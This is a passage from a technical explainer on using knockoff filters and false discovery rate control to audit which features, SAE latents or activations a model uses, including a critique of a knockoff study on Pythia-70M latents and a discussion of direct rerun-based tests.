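An admissible score can still have little power. For example, the version of SHAP that credits correlated features gives a close copy much of its original's credit, which makes $W_j$ smaller. Averaging SHAP values without taking absolute values is also admissible, but positive and negative contributions largely cancel out.

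The auditor should choose the score before seeing any lists. Trying several scores and keeping the one that selects the most features breaks the guarantee, because that choice depends on the signs of the $W$'s. An auditor who cannot decide between SHAP and gradients can use SHAP in some runs and gradients in others, then average the e-values from all the runs.

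## Can valid knockoffs be made for text, images and internal activations?

The coin-flip argument needs exchangeable copies as well as an admissible score, and copies can fail in two ways. A copy that is nearly identical to its original gets almost the same score, so the auditor loses power. If the copies come from the wrong distribution, the error bound no longer holds, because the signs of null features are not equally likely to be positive or negative. Collecting more outputs can make up for lost power, but it can also increase the damage from a wrong distribution.

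### Near-duplicate features

If two features have a correlation of 0.99 and share one $s$, then $s$ can be at most 0.02 with a single knockoff copy, so each feature has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy. With five simultaneous copies, the maximum $s$ falls to $\tfrac{6}{5} \times 0.01 = 0.012$, and the minimum correlation rises to 0.988.

With a linear surrogate, the number of queries needed to detect a given effect is proportional to $1/s$. The auditor needs 50 times as many queries with one copy, and 83 times as many with five, as for a feature that is uncorrelated with its copy. An auditor who can query the model cheaply might accept that, but at a correlation of 0.9999 even one copy requires 5,000 times as many.

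If all 300 features of the credit model share this $s$, even features independent of all the others get copies that correlate with them at 0.98. If each $s_j$ is chosen separately, only the correlated pair gets copies this close to the originals.

### Testing correlated features as a group

The auditor can also test the two features together. Group knockoffs only have to be exchangeable under swaps of whole groups, so the copies can differ much more from the originals. In the Gaussian recipe, $D$ has one block per group instead of one number per feature, and $2\Sigma - D$ must still have no negative eigenvalue.

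If the pair is independent of all other features, its block can equal its own covariance matrix. The copy is then a new pair whose members have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and zero with the originals. Each group gets a single score, such as the sum of its members' scores, and a single $W$. A group is null if its members together add no information about the response once the features outside it are known. With these definitions, the coin-flip argument applies to groups as before.

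The resulting claim is coarser because, as with the employment columns, selecting a group does not show which of its members the model uses. The FDR also applies to groups, not individual features. Suppose an auditor selects 20 groups of ten features, and two of the groups contain no feature that influences the model. If only one feature matters in each of the other 18, then 182 of the 200 listed features have no influence, even though only 10% of the selected groups are false.

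The minimum list length also applies to groups. If the auditor sorts 300 features into 30 groups and sets $q = 0.1$, knockoff+ selects at least 10 of the 30 groups or none. The auditor should form the groups from the inputs alone, because choosing them after seeing the outputs could favour groups that look important by chance.

### How far a wrong feature model can raise the FDR

An auditor rarely knows the feature distribution exactly. Barber and colleagues derived a bound on how much the resulting errors can raise the FDR. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the other features, and $Q_j$ the estimate behind the copies. For $n$ rows of data, they define

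$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}.$$

The sum is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed data are than the same data with feature $j$ and its copy swapped. If the estimate is exact, both arrangements are equally probable and the sum is zero. A sum of 0.5 means the observed arrangement is 1.65 times as probable as the swapped one. The sum's expected value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two arrangements, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart.

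For knockoff+, the bound is

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \min_{\varepsilon \ge 0} \Big\{ q\,e^{\varepsilon} + P\big(\max_{j \in \mathcal{H}_0} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \varepsilon\big) \Big\}.$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$ and there is a 1% chance that at least one null feature's sum exceeds 0.2. The FDR is then at most 13.2%. If the sums can reach 2.3, the bound is about 100%, which makes it useless.

Because the sum runs over every row, a small error per row adds up as the auditor makes more queries. Barber and colleagues show that if no row's term can exceed $\delta$, then with probability at least $1 - 1/p$ every feature's sum is at most

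$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2} + 2\delta\sqrt{n \log p}.$$

With 300 features and 10,000 queries, $\delta = 0.0004$ gives an FDR bound of about 12.5%. To get this bound, the ratio inside the logarithm must be accurate to 0.04% in every row. With a million queries, the same bound requires a $\delta$ ten times smaller. An auditor who adds queries to separate near-duplicates therefore also needs a more accurate feature model.

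The theorem also assumes that the auditor estimates the feature distribution from separate inputs. For Gaussian features whose inverse covariance matrix has at most $k$ non-zero entries per column, the separate sample should be much larger than $n k \log^2 p$. With $k = 10$ and the numbers above, $n k \log^2 p$ is about 3.25 million inputs, ignoring constants. Most studies have many unlabelled inputs and few labelled ones, which suits this requirement, but an auditor who queries the model on every available input has none left to estimate the feature distribution.

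These figures describe the worst case, in which every flaw in the copies affects the score. A real score summarises the data, and most flaws may not affect it. *Robust inference with knockoffs* gives the example of a score that depends only on how strongly each column correlates with the response. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) studies whether Gaussian copies that match only the features' means and covariances can control the FDR in large samples. A flexible surrogate, such as a neural network, can be sensitive to much more than means and covariances.

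No bound that holds for every selection method can be much better. For a feature whose sum is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability $c$, Barber and colleagues construct a response and a selection method with an FDR of exactly $q$ when $Q_j$ is correct but at least $q(1 + c(1 - e^{-\varepsilon}))$ when $P_j is correct. Even if a few features have bad copies, the null features whose sums are at most $\varepsilon$ make up an expected share of at most $q e^{\varepsilon}$ of the list.

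### How to detect bad copies

In *When Knockoffs fail*, Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to distinguish rows of original features from rows of copies. If the two have the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on new rows should be about 50%. A clearly higher accuracy means the copies are not exchangeable.

One simulation used 500 observations of 500 Gaussian features on a three-dimensional grid, which was smoothed to make neighbouring features more correlated. Fifty features affected the response. Gaussian copies kept the FDR below the target when there was little smoothing, but with more smoothing the FDR rose well above it and the classifier increasingly distinguished the copies from the real features. Because the features really were Gaussian, the failure came entirely from estimating the covariance matrix. The $W$'s of null features were almost perfectly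 symmetric around zero with the true matrix, but shifted towards positive values with the estimated one.

Blain and colleagues also tested knockoffs on real brain scans, using 1,556 samples per dataset and 1,000 features that each averaged the signal in one brain region. They simulated the responses so that they knew which features mattered. Across 42 pairs of datasets, the classifier recognised Gaussian copies with 95% accuracy, and all five knockoff-based selection methods lost error control. In the earlier simulation, the smoothing chosen to resemble brain scans had caused no such failure. An auditor should therefore run the classifier on the actual features rather than rely on a simulation that resembles them.

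Generating the copies by regression fixed the problem. This method predicts each feature from all the others and adds a prediction error from a random row. The classifier's accuracy fell to 51%, and the selection methods controlled errors again.

The full version of this method builds the copies one at a time, and each regression also uses the copies already made. A faster version ignores earlier copies, so all the regressions can run in parallel. For two Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$, the fast version gives copies that correlate with each other at $\rho^3$ instead of $\rho$. The difference is small at $\rho = 0.99$, where the copies correlate at 0.97, but large at $\rho = 0.5$, where they correlate at 0.125. This fits Blain and colleagues' view that the shortcut is reasonable when features depend strongly on one another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues stress that such copies are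 not valid knockoffs in general, though Semi-knockoffs do not need them to be.

Copies can be invalid even when a classifier cannot tell them from the originals. Blain and colleagues took valid copies and shuffled half of them between rows. This left the set of copies unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy could not change, but the procedure no longer controlled the FDR. They suggest checking whether the best one-to-one matching between original rows and copies recovers the true pairs. This check can wrongly flag valid copies, because when the features are independent, valid copies can be independent of the originals, which makes the best matching arbitrary.

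The classifier also cannot detect very small errors. With an error of $\delta = 0.0004$, even the best possible classifier would correctly tell a row from its swapped version only 50.01% of the time. With 10,000 rows, the measured accuracy has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The test can therefore detect bad copies but cannot show that the worst-case bound is close to the target.

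A more direct check is to add features known to be null. Reyero Lobo and colleagues did this with breast cancer data, adding an artificial null feature that correlated at 0.6 with the original ones. An auditor could add 100 columns, each a noisy mixture of real features, that the audited model never receives. About half of their $W$'s should be positive. If 65 or more are positive, something is wrong with the copies or the score, because this would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A roughly even split is less conclusive, because artificial columns may be easier to copy than real ones.

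### Why repeated draws keep the error

Averaging over draws cannot correct a wrong feature distribution, because the e-BH bound depends on the expected e-values of the null features. Let

$$B = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{H}_0} \mathbb{E}[e_j]$$

for a single run. Valid copies guarantee that $B \le 1$, but copies from a wrong distribution can push it higher. If the auditor draws all $M$ sets of copies from the same wrong distribution, every run has the same $B$. The expectation of an average is the average of the expectations, so the averaged e-values have this same $B$ too. The FDR bound is therefore $qB$ for any number of draws. Suppose each null feature scores higher than its copy 60% of the time, independently of the others. At a fixed cut-off, the expected ratio $V^+/(1+V^-)$ is just under $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, so a 10% target becomes a bound of about 15%. The actual FDR may still be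 below 10%, because averaged e-values are usually conservative, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Averaging can make the error harder to notice. A null feature may beat its bad copies in nearly every draw and so look like a stable finding. Simultaneous copies have the same problem. If all five copies of a null feature come from the wrong distribution, the original's chance of scoring highest need not be one in six.

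### Generators for data that are not Gaussian

Candès and colleagues gave a general method for any type of data. It draws each copy in turn from the distribution of that feature given all the other original features and the copies already drawn. The copies are exactly valid if the analyst knows all these distributions, but analysts rarely do. *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the theory covers categories and counts, but that the standard R package accepts only continuous features. *Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data* (2025) extends the residual approach to tables with mixed types of data.

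*Deep Knockoffs* (2018) trained a deep generative model to produce copies and scored them by how well the joint distribution of features and copies satisfied exchangeability. In February 2019, Barber and colleagues described the approach as extremely effective in experiments. Blain and colleagues tested deep knockoffs and copies from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses data into a short code and generates new data from it. In their simulations, the classifier could distinguish both kinds of copy from the original features once there were more than 100 features. With 500 features, 2,000 observations were not enough to prevent this. An auditor may have millions of inputs, so this result doesn't rule out deep generators for audits, but the auditor would have to check their copies.

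### Words

A masked language model, which fills in blanks in a text, estimates the distribution of a word given its context. An auditor could mask each word in turn and use the word the model fills in as its copy. This is the parallel shortcut again, because each copy depends only on the original words. Suppose two words each have a British and an American spelling, both equally common, and the two words follow the same convention in 95% of texts. Their copies would follow the same convention in only 86%, and a classifier could detect the difference.

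Many words are also nearly determined by their context. Before "York", a good model will nearly always suggest "New". If the knockoff equals the original word in 98% of texts, only 200 out of 10,000 texts help to tell them apart.

Word positions are also a problem, because the seventeenth word of one text does not play the same role as the seventeenth word of another. The knockoff filter requires features that mean the same thing in every row, such as whether a complaint mentions a refund. A masked model does not directly provide a joint distribution for such features.

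Templates avoid both the positional problem and the need to estimate a distribution. To audit a hiring model, for instance, the auditor could write one CV with slots for the name, the university and the years of experience, and fill each slot independently at random. The feature distribution is then known exactly, and a second independent draw is a valid knockoff. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also say it is reasonable to assume a known distribution in controlled experiments. The resulting list of features would cover only the slots in that template, and some of the combinations may be unrealistic.

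*A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) uses a language model's rewrites as knockoffs for whole texts, to tell human writing from AI writing. It selects texts instead of features, so it does not show how to make knockoffs for individual words. False discovery rates were low with several detectors in its experiments. However, the paper acknowledges that real rewriting models do not exactly satisfy exchangeability, and it recommends checking the symmetry of the statistics when the calibration data come from a different domain.

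### Image patches

For images, an inpainting model can generate a copy of a patch from its surroundings. Exchangeability is hard to satisfy because replacing any set of patches with their copies must give an image that looks as natural as a real one. Edges, lighting and texture have to match across every boundary, so each copy closely resembles its original. Larger patches leave more room for variation, but the auditor then learns less about which part of the image matters. As with words, a patch also needs a stable meaning across images, which is more plausible for aligned chest X-rays than for holiday photos.

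Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, used a VAE to generate knockoffs of handwritten digits, then replaced pixels with their knockoffs to find the regions that change a classifier's decision. They hoped to avoid two problems with other replacements. Crude ones, such as blanked-out pixels, produce false positives because the altered images look unlike the training data, while realistic ones can miss important regions because they resemble the original too closely. A VAE with a code of five numbers did better than one with 16, which overfitted and gave a poor compromise between the two problems.

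Popescu and colleagues did not apply the knockoff filter, and their copies would probably not satisfy its conditions. They replaced one pixel at a time and started each step from the partly replaced image, so later steps no longer used the original values of earlier pixels. With two Gaussian features, this procedure gives copies that correlate correctly with each other, but the copy of the second feature correlates with the original first feature at $\rho^3$ instead of $\rho$ (0.73 instead of 0.9, for example). A classifier that compares whole originals with whole copies could not detect this error, because the two have the same distribution. To detect it, the auditor would have to swap only some features with their copies and check whether the joint distribution of originals and copies changes.

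### Latents and other activations

SAE latents are mostly zero and, in common designs, never negative. Gaussian copies have neither property, though *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) used them in the first knockoff study of such latents. Suppose a latent equals 1 for 2% of tokens (the word pieces a language model processes) and 0 for the rest. A Gaussian copy with the same mean and variance is negative for 44% of tokens and practically never exactly zero. In an equal mix of original and copied values from this one latent, labelling every non-zero value a copy and every zero an original would be right 99% of the time.

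The robustness bound does not help here because it assumes that $P_j$ and $Q_j$ allow the same values. A Gaussian copy takes values that the latent can never take, so the divergence in the formula above would be infinite. Barber and colleagues write that their theory extends to such cases, but they do not give the details.

Whether the FDR rises depends on the score. Suppose a "comma" latent affects the output, while a null "punctuation" latent is active for almost the same tokens. The real punctuation latent separates those tokens cleanly, but its Gaussian copy blurs the boundary, even though both have the same correlation with the comma latent. A surrogate built from decision trees may therefore use the real punctuation latent, rather than its copy, as a stand-in for the comma latent, and the null latent will then score higher than its copy too often. A score that depends only on correlations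 might be unaffected by this difference.

Gut bacteria counts also contain many zeros, and simulations with them show that unrealistic copies can sometimes be harmless. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Knockoff Generators for Feature Selection Under Complex Data Structure* (2021), Gaussian copies controlled the FDR better than the paper's own, more flexible generator. The simulated response was linear in the logarithms of the abundances, which may explain why the distribution of the copies mattered so little. A language model's response to its latents is unlikely to be that simple.

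Other studies of bacteria deal with the zeros directly. Xie and Lederer replaced each zero with half the smallest observed value, but for a latent this would only move the spike from zero to another number. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) models each count with a distribution that allows extra zeros, and links the counts through a Gaussian copula, which describes their dependence with a correlation matrix. A similar model for latents could produce copies with the right share of zeros and no negative values, but the dependence between latents would still be hard to estimate. Two independent latents that are each active for one token in 1,000 are active together only once in a million tokens, so the auditor would need many millions of tokens to learn whether two latents are active together less often than chance would predict.

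Ordinary activations, such as layer outputs before an SAE rewrites them, are often continuous, so Gaussian copies of them are harder to spot. But they can still have extreme values, and Barber and colleagues cite experiments in which copies that matched only means and covariances failed to control the FDR when the features had heavy tails.

A better generator cannot solve the problem for SAEs that keep exactly $k$ latents active for every token. Exchangeability requires that a row still have exactly $k$ active latents after any one latent is swapped with its copy. The copy must therefore be active for exactly the same tokens as the original, and can differ only in how strongly it is active. If a latent influences the output only by being on or off, its copy carries the same information, and the filter cannot distinguish the two.

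## What did the first test on a language model's internal features show?

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, published by Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar in November 2025, was the first study to apply knockoffs to a language model's internal features. It tested 512 SAE latents and selected 129 at a target FDR of 10%. Enkhbayar concluded that about a quarter of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The evidence for the first claim is reasonable if the knockoff copies were good enough, but the second doesn't follow. Neither claim is about what drives the model's output.

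### How the study selected 129 latents

The model was Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and the latents came from an existing SAE for its layer 3. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences through the model. People had already labelled each sentence as positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and then applied the filter:

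1. Estimate the covariance matrix of the 512 latents from the same sentences, adding 0.002 to each diagonal entry for numerical stability.
2. Draw one set of Gaussian copies, with the same $s$ for every latent.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty that predicts the label from all 1,024 columns.
4. Compute $W$ from the sizes of the coefficients and apply knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$.

The values of $W$ ranged from −0.445 to 1.553, and the cut-off was 0.158. The selected latents included common and rare ones. The highest-ranked was active on 74% of the inputs and the third-ranked on 5%.

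Several of these choices were sound. Enkhbayar screened the latents by activation alone, so the screening could not favour latents that happened to correlate with the labels. The regression treats originals and copies alike, so the score is admissible. Enkhbayar also released the code. The paper rightly points out that researchers who test hundreds of latents by intervening on them also need to correct for multiple tests.

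However, the screening changes the hypothesis being tested. A latent is null here if it adds no information beyond the other 511 latents kept by the screening, rather than beyond all the others in the SAE. One of the 129 selected latents could have been selected only because it is correlated with one of the 32,256 that the screening removed.

### Why the result is about labels, not the model's behaviour

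Enkhbayar used each review's human label as the response variable and did not use any of Pythia-70M's predictions. A latent that is active on the word "terrible" would help to predict the label even if no later layer used it. The study can therefore show that layer 3 contains information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it.

Enkhbayar describes the method as separating "real computational patterns" from spurious correlations, which claims more than the evidence supports. In the limitations section, Enkhbayar acknowledges that a statistical association with the task does not necessarily imply causal importance, and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

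Replacing the labels with the model's own output would bring the test closer to an audit, but it still would not show what happens when someone changes a latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) cite Enkhbayar's study in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* as work that controls selection errors but does not test the effects of interventions. For their own response variable, they used the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and they studied four models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

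Ordinary prompts show how a model behaves only at the activations those prompts produce. Switching off a latent can move the activations somewhere no ordinary prompt reaches, so two models could agree on every ordinary prompt and still react differently to that change. Guo and colleagues prove that, unless such differences can be ruled out, no score computed only from observed activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect. This includes knockoff statistics, although their experiments used a different selection method.

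The problem also appeared in practice. They fitted linear models to the observed data and used them to predict the effect of switching off a single latent. These predictions had the right sign in only 17–35% of the cases where the intervention had any effect, counting a prediction of no change as wrong. Predictions from the language model's gradients had the right sign in 91–97%. In one example, which they picked after seeing the results, a Gemma model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%.

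### How good were the copies?

Enkhbayar writes that the guarantee makes "no assumptions about feature independence or normality". That is true of knockoffs in general but not of Gaussian copies, which fit SAE latents badly. The abstract mentions the Gaussian approximation, but the paper reports no test of whether the copies can be distinguished from real latents.

It also doesn't report $s$, so readers cannot tell how close the copies are to the originals. The recipe sets $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, capped at 0.95. Adding 0.002 to the diagonal keeps every eigenvalue at or above 0.002, so $s$ could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.95.

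The lower end of this range is plausible. The recipe as printed centres the latents but does not rescale them to equal variance, so a latent with variance $v$ has a correlation of about $1 - s/v$ with its copy. The smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed the smallest variance, so one latent that hardly varies limits $s$ for all 512. If that latent had a variance of 0.02, $s$ could be at most 0.044, and a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of at least about 0.96 with its copy. Many informative latents could then have gone unselected because their copies were too similar to them.

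### How many of the latents are noise?

At $q = 0.1$, the filter could select 129 latents only if at most 11 had a $W$ of −0.158 or below. If there were no ties, the number was exactly 11, because with fewer the filter could have lowered the cut-off past the next latent, whatever its sign, and still met the target. The filter adds one to this count, so the estimated false share is 12/129, or 9.3%.

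Enkhbayar suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the 10% is a limit on the expected share of false positives, as Enkhbayar correctly says elsewhere, so a single list can exceed it. For example, suppose 32 null latents had a $W$ of at least 0.158 in absolute size, and their signs were fair coin flips. There would be a 5.5% chance that 11 or fewer were negative, which would leave at least 21 false positives among the 129 discoveries, or at least 16%.

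The claim that 75% of the latents are noise has a different problem, because it treats every unselected latent as null, including any with weak effects or near-identical copies. The study's figures suggest that more than a quarter of the latents are informative. Of the 512 latents, 332 had a positive $W$, so at most 180 had a negative one. Null latents should be split about equally between the two groups, so the excess of at least 152 positives must come mostly from informative latents. If the copies are valid, this gives a rough lower estimate of 152 informative latents, or 30%, with a standard error of up to about 20. The estimate is a lower one because some informative latents will also have a negative $W$.

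Enkhbayar also cites the gap between selected and unselected latents as evidence of a signal. The average $W$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of the others, and the two groups' means differed by 1.79 standard deviations. But the filter created much of this gap by putting the largest values in one group. Separating the top quarter of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2 and a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations. The better evidence is that 129 latents had a $W$ of at least 0.158, while only 11 had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower.

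The reported accuracy of 77.4% is also hard to interpret, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences used to fit the regression. The paper attributes it to all 1,024 columns in one passage and to the selected latents alone in another. An ordinary linear regression on 1,024 columns of noise would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 random labels in its own training data, compared with about 57% for 129 columns. A penalty would lower both figures, but 77.4% is more impressive if it came from the 129 selected latents. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided this problem.

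Enkhbayar interprets the latents with the most negative $W$'s as patterns misleading for the task. But null latents score below their copies about half the time by chance, and a new set of copies could easily reverse several of these signs.

### How stable would a latent have to be?

The study used one set of copies and one random seed. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce the list, but it does not show that a different seed would give a similar one.

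We can work out what it would take for the 129 latents to survive repeated draws. With 11 large negative values, each selected latent gets an e-value of $512/12 \approx 42.7$. To keep 129 latents at $q = 0.1$, e-BH requires each of them to have an average of at least

$$\frac{512}{0.1 \times 129} \approx 39.7.$$

If every draw had the same counts, each latent would therefore have to be selected in about 93% of the draws.

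The averaged procedure leaves very little room for instability. It could return a list of 120 latents only if all of them were selected in every draw, and no shorter list could qualify. If ten of the 129 were selected too rarely and no others replaced them, the procedure would return nothing, even if the remaining 119 were selected every time.

This calculation uses the 10% target for both the individual draws and the final list. With draws at 5%, as Ren and Barber recommend, the required frequency would fall to about half of the draws, provided each draw selected about as many latents as the final list. But each draw would have to meet the stricter target. Given the negative values Enkhbayar reports, Enkhbayar's draw would have needed 20 latents with a $W$ above 0.445, or 40 above 0.393, or 100 above 0.297. The paper tabulates only the ten largest values, all above 0.8, so it is unclear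 whether the draw would have selected any latents at 5%.

### Why a random network can also produce discoveries

Even a stable list of truly informative latents might reveal nothing about what the model learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond.

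One of their experiments is close to Enkhbayar's. They took BERT, an older language model, and trained a linear classifier on the average activations of each layer to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights they had reset to random values. The classifiers for every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those for the random networks, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

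A random network can do this because it still responds to its input. The word "terrible" enters the network in the same form each time and affects the activations in a way that a classifier can learn to recognise. But when Méloux and colleagues predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers of the trained BERT model did significantly better than the random networks.

Multiple-testing correction removed the salmon's apparent brain activity because it was noise, but it would not solve the random-network problem, where the information about sentiment is real. If the knockoff filter selected 100 latents from a random network, most of them could be true discoveries under the conditional independence null, but they would not show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

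Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, and FDR control addresses only part of one of them:

- Estimation error comes from having limited data. FDR control limits how many chance associations end up on the list, on average, but does not make the list stable.
- Misspecification means that no explanation of the chosen type fits well. For example, a list of individual latents may be a poor description of a computation that depends on how they combine.
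- Non-identifiability means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well, as when two latents are exact duplicates.
- A mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim occurs when, for example, a researcher measures information about human labels and draws conclusions about the model's computation.

Comparing a trained model with random networks mainly tests whether a result depends on training, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained model equally well.

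### The missing control

Enkhbayar's study would be much more informative if someone repeated it on versions of Pythia-70M with random weights. Each version would need its own SAE, because one trained on the original model's activations might not suit a random network's. The sentences, labels, number of latents and target would stay the same.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) built such networks for *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained SAEs on the results. The random networks often scored about as well as trained ones on an automated test of how well people or models could describe the latents. The random networks' latents tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which may be enough to predict the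 sentiment of a film review. But the gap in scores was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, so the outcome of the control is hard to predict.

Randomising the SAE while keeping the trained model would also help. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing some parts of the SAE at random values and training the rest. These SAEs scored 0.69 on a test of how well a few latents predict labelled concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. They also matched or nearly matched fully trained SAEs on interpretability and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

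Each control would answer a different question:

| What to randomise | What a similar list length and accuracy would suggest |
|---|---|
| All the model's weights | The words in the reviews are enough, and the result says little about what the model learned |
| All weights except the word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) | The information may come from the learned embeddings, with little added by the first few layers |
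| Part of the SAE | The trained activations contain information about sentiment, but the SAE's learned latents are not special |
| The sentiment labels | The copies, the score or the code is faulty, because every latent is now null |

With shuffled labels, the filter should return a non-empty list at most 10% of the time. This check takes little compute but is easy to pass, because bad copies do the most harm when a null latent is correlated with an informative one, and shuffling leaves no informative latents.

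Comparing only the number of selected latents could be misleading, because a random network's latents may be less correlated with one another, which would allow a larger $s$ and make them easier to select. Researchers running the control should therefore report $s$ for each network and compare accuracy on new sentences. Twenty random networks would be enough for a basic test, since the p-value would be 1/21, just under 0.05, if the trained model beat all of them.

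If the random networks gave short lists and poor accuracy at a similar $s$, we could conclude that training had made sentiment easier to read from layer 3. This would strengthen Enkhbayar's result, but the selected latents might still have little effect on the model's output.

In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a latent passed the initial test if it was much more active than usual before a particular next token. The test rejected all 16 artificial latents, including random directions and scrambled versions of real latents. A second test, on larger Pythia models, removed each strongly associated latent's contribution. This harmed predictions of the latent's associated token more than other predictions for 45% of the latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity. The initial test was therefore useful, but more than half of the latents that passed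 it had no detectable effect specific to their token.

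## What do tests that query the model directly offer instead?

An auditor can change one input of a model and run it again, whereas a geneticist cannot change one variant in a patient's genome to see whether the disease goes away. If the question is only whether the model uses a feature, this makes knockoffs unnecessary. If the auditor changes only an applicant's postcode and the credit score moves from 612 to 615, the model uses postcode, and no error rate is needed because chance played no part. The check also works for redundant features. The auditor can change annual income without changing monthly income, although both count as having no influence under the conditional independence null.

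A rerun cannot prove that a feature has no influence, because the feature may matter only for inputs that the auditor never tried. In a dense network, changing almost any feature will change the output, so the test will flag nearly all of them as features the model uses. Auditors therefore still need statistics to determine which effects are large, which are surprising for a particular prediction, and which patterns in a model's random outputs are real.

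### Testing whether an effect is large enough

The knockoff proof fails if features with effects below some tolerance count as null, but this kind of null is easy to test by rerunning the model. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) replaces a feature with a reference value, such as its average in the training data, and records how much the model's loss rises for each row of test data. If the median rise is at most some chosen value, each row has at most a 50% chance of exceeding that value. In the worst case, the number of rows that exceed it has the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses, which gives an exact p-value. The test assumes independent rows but needs no model of the feature distribution.

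AICO measures the loss against true outcomes, so it misses features that the model uses but that don't make it more accurate. An auditor could instead measure how much the output changes. If the tolerance is one point and replacing an applicant's debt moves the score by more than that for 5,200 of 10,000 applicants, the p-value is about 0.00003. With 300 features and a 10% target, the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule, which allows any dependence between the tests, would select debt even if no other feature qualified. Features with smaller effects remain null however many queries the auditor makes.

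The median can hide effects on a minority. If a feature moves the score by 50 points for 10% of applicants and does nothing for the rest, its median effect is zero, so it counts as null. The auditor could instead use the same kind of count to test whether the effect exceeds the tolerance for more than, say, 5% of applicants. The reference value also matters. Replacing income with the average will barely affect people who earn about the average, and it can create unrealistic applicants.

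Giesecke and colleagues applied their test to credit card defaults among 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. At the 1% level, the significant features were recent repayment status, marital status, sex and age. The median effects of the three personal characteristics were at least ten times smaller than those of repayment status.

They also compared several methods on simulated data with 12 influential features and seven null ones. Over ten trials at the 5% level, AICO selected no null features, while Gaussian knockoffs made 21 false selections and deep knockoffs made eight. These counts are weaker evidence against knockoffs than they appear, because knockoff+ at a 5% target must select at least 20 features or none, and the simulation had only 19. The knockoff results therefore presumably come from the looser rule, which doesn't add one to the estimated number of false selections. With so few features,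 that rule selects every feature whose $W$ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative $W$. Even perfect knockoff copies would produce about ten false selections in ten trials under this rule.

Language models add a complication because their outputs can vary between runs on the same prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) samples many responses to the original prompt and to an altered one, converts them to numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and tests whether the two distributions differ. It reports a p-value and an effect size. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses a broader null hypothesis that allows for changes to the query that preserve its meaning. This also avoids counting every tiny difference as influence.

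### Two tests for a single prediction

Burns and colleagues propose two ways to test whether a feature's value had a surprising effect on a single prediction. The Interpretability Randomization Test draws many replacements for each feature:

1. Run the model on the original input and compute a statistic $t$ from its output, such as the score for the predicted class.
2. For feature $j$, draw $K$ replacement values given the other features. Run the model on each altered input and compute the statistics $\tilde t_j^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde t_j^{(K)}$.
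3. Compute the p-value
$$\hat p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde t_j^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K+1}.$$
4. Repeat for every feature and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to the p-values.

A feature gets a small p-value if few replacements produce a statistic as large as the original.

The One-Shot Feature Test draws one replacement per feature and borrows the knockoff threshold:

1. Compute $t$ for the original input.
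2. For each feature, draw one replacement, run the model and compute $\tilde t_j$.
3. Set $z_j = t - \tilde t_j$.
4. Apply the knockoff+ cut-off to the $z_j$ as if they were $W$'s.

These versions test for features that raise the output. To detect effects in either direction, the one-shot test draws a second replacement and measures how far its output is from the original output and from the first replacement's output.

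### How the two tests performed

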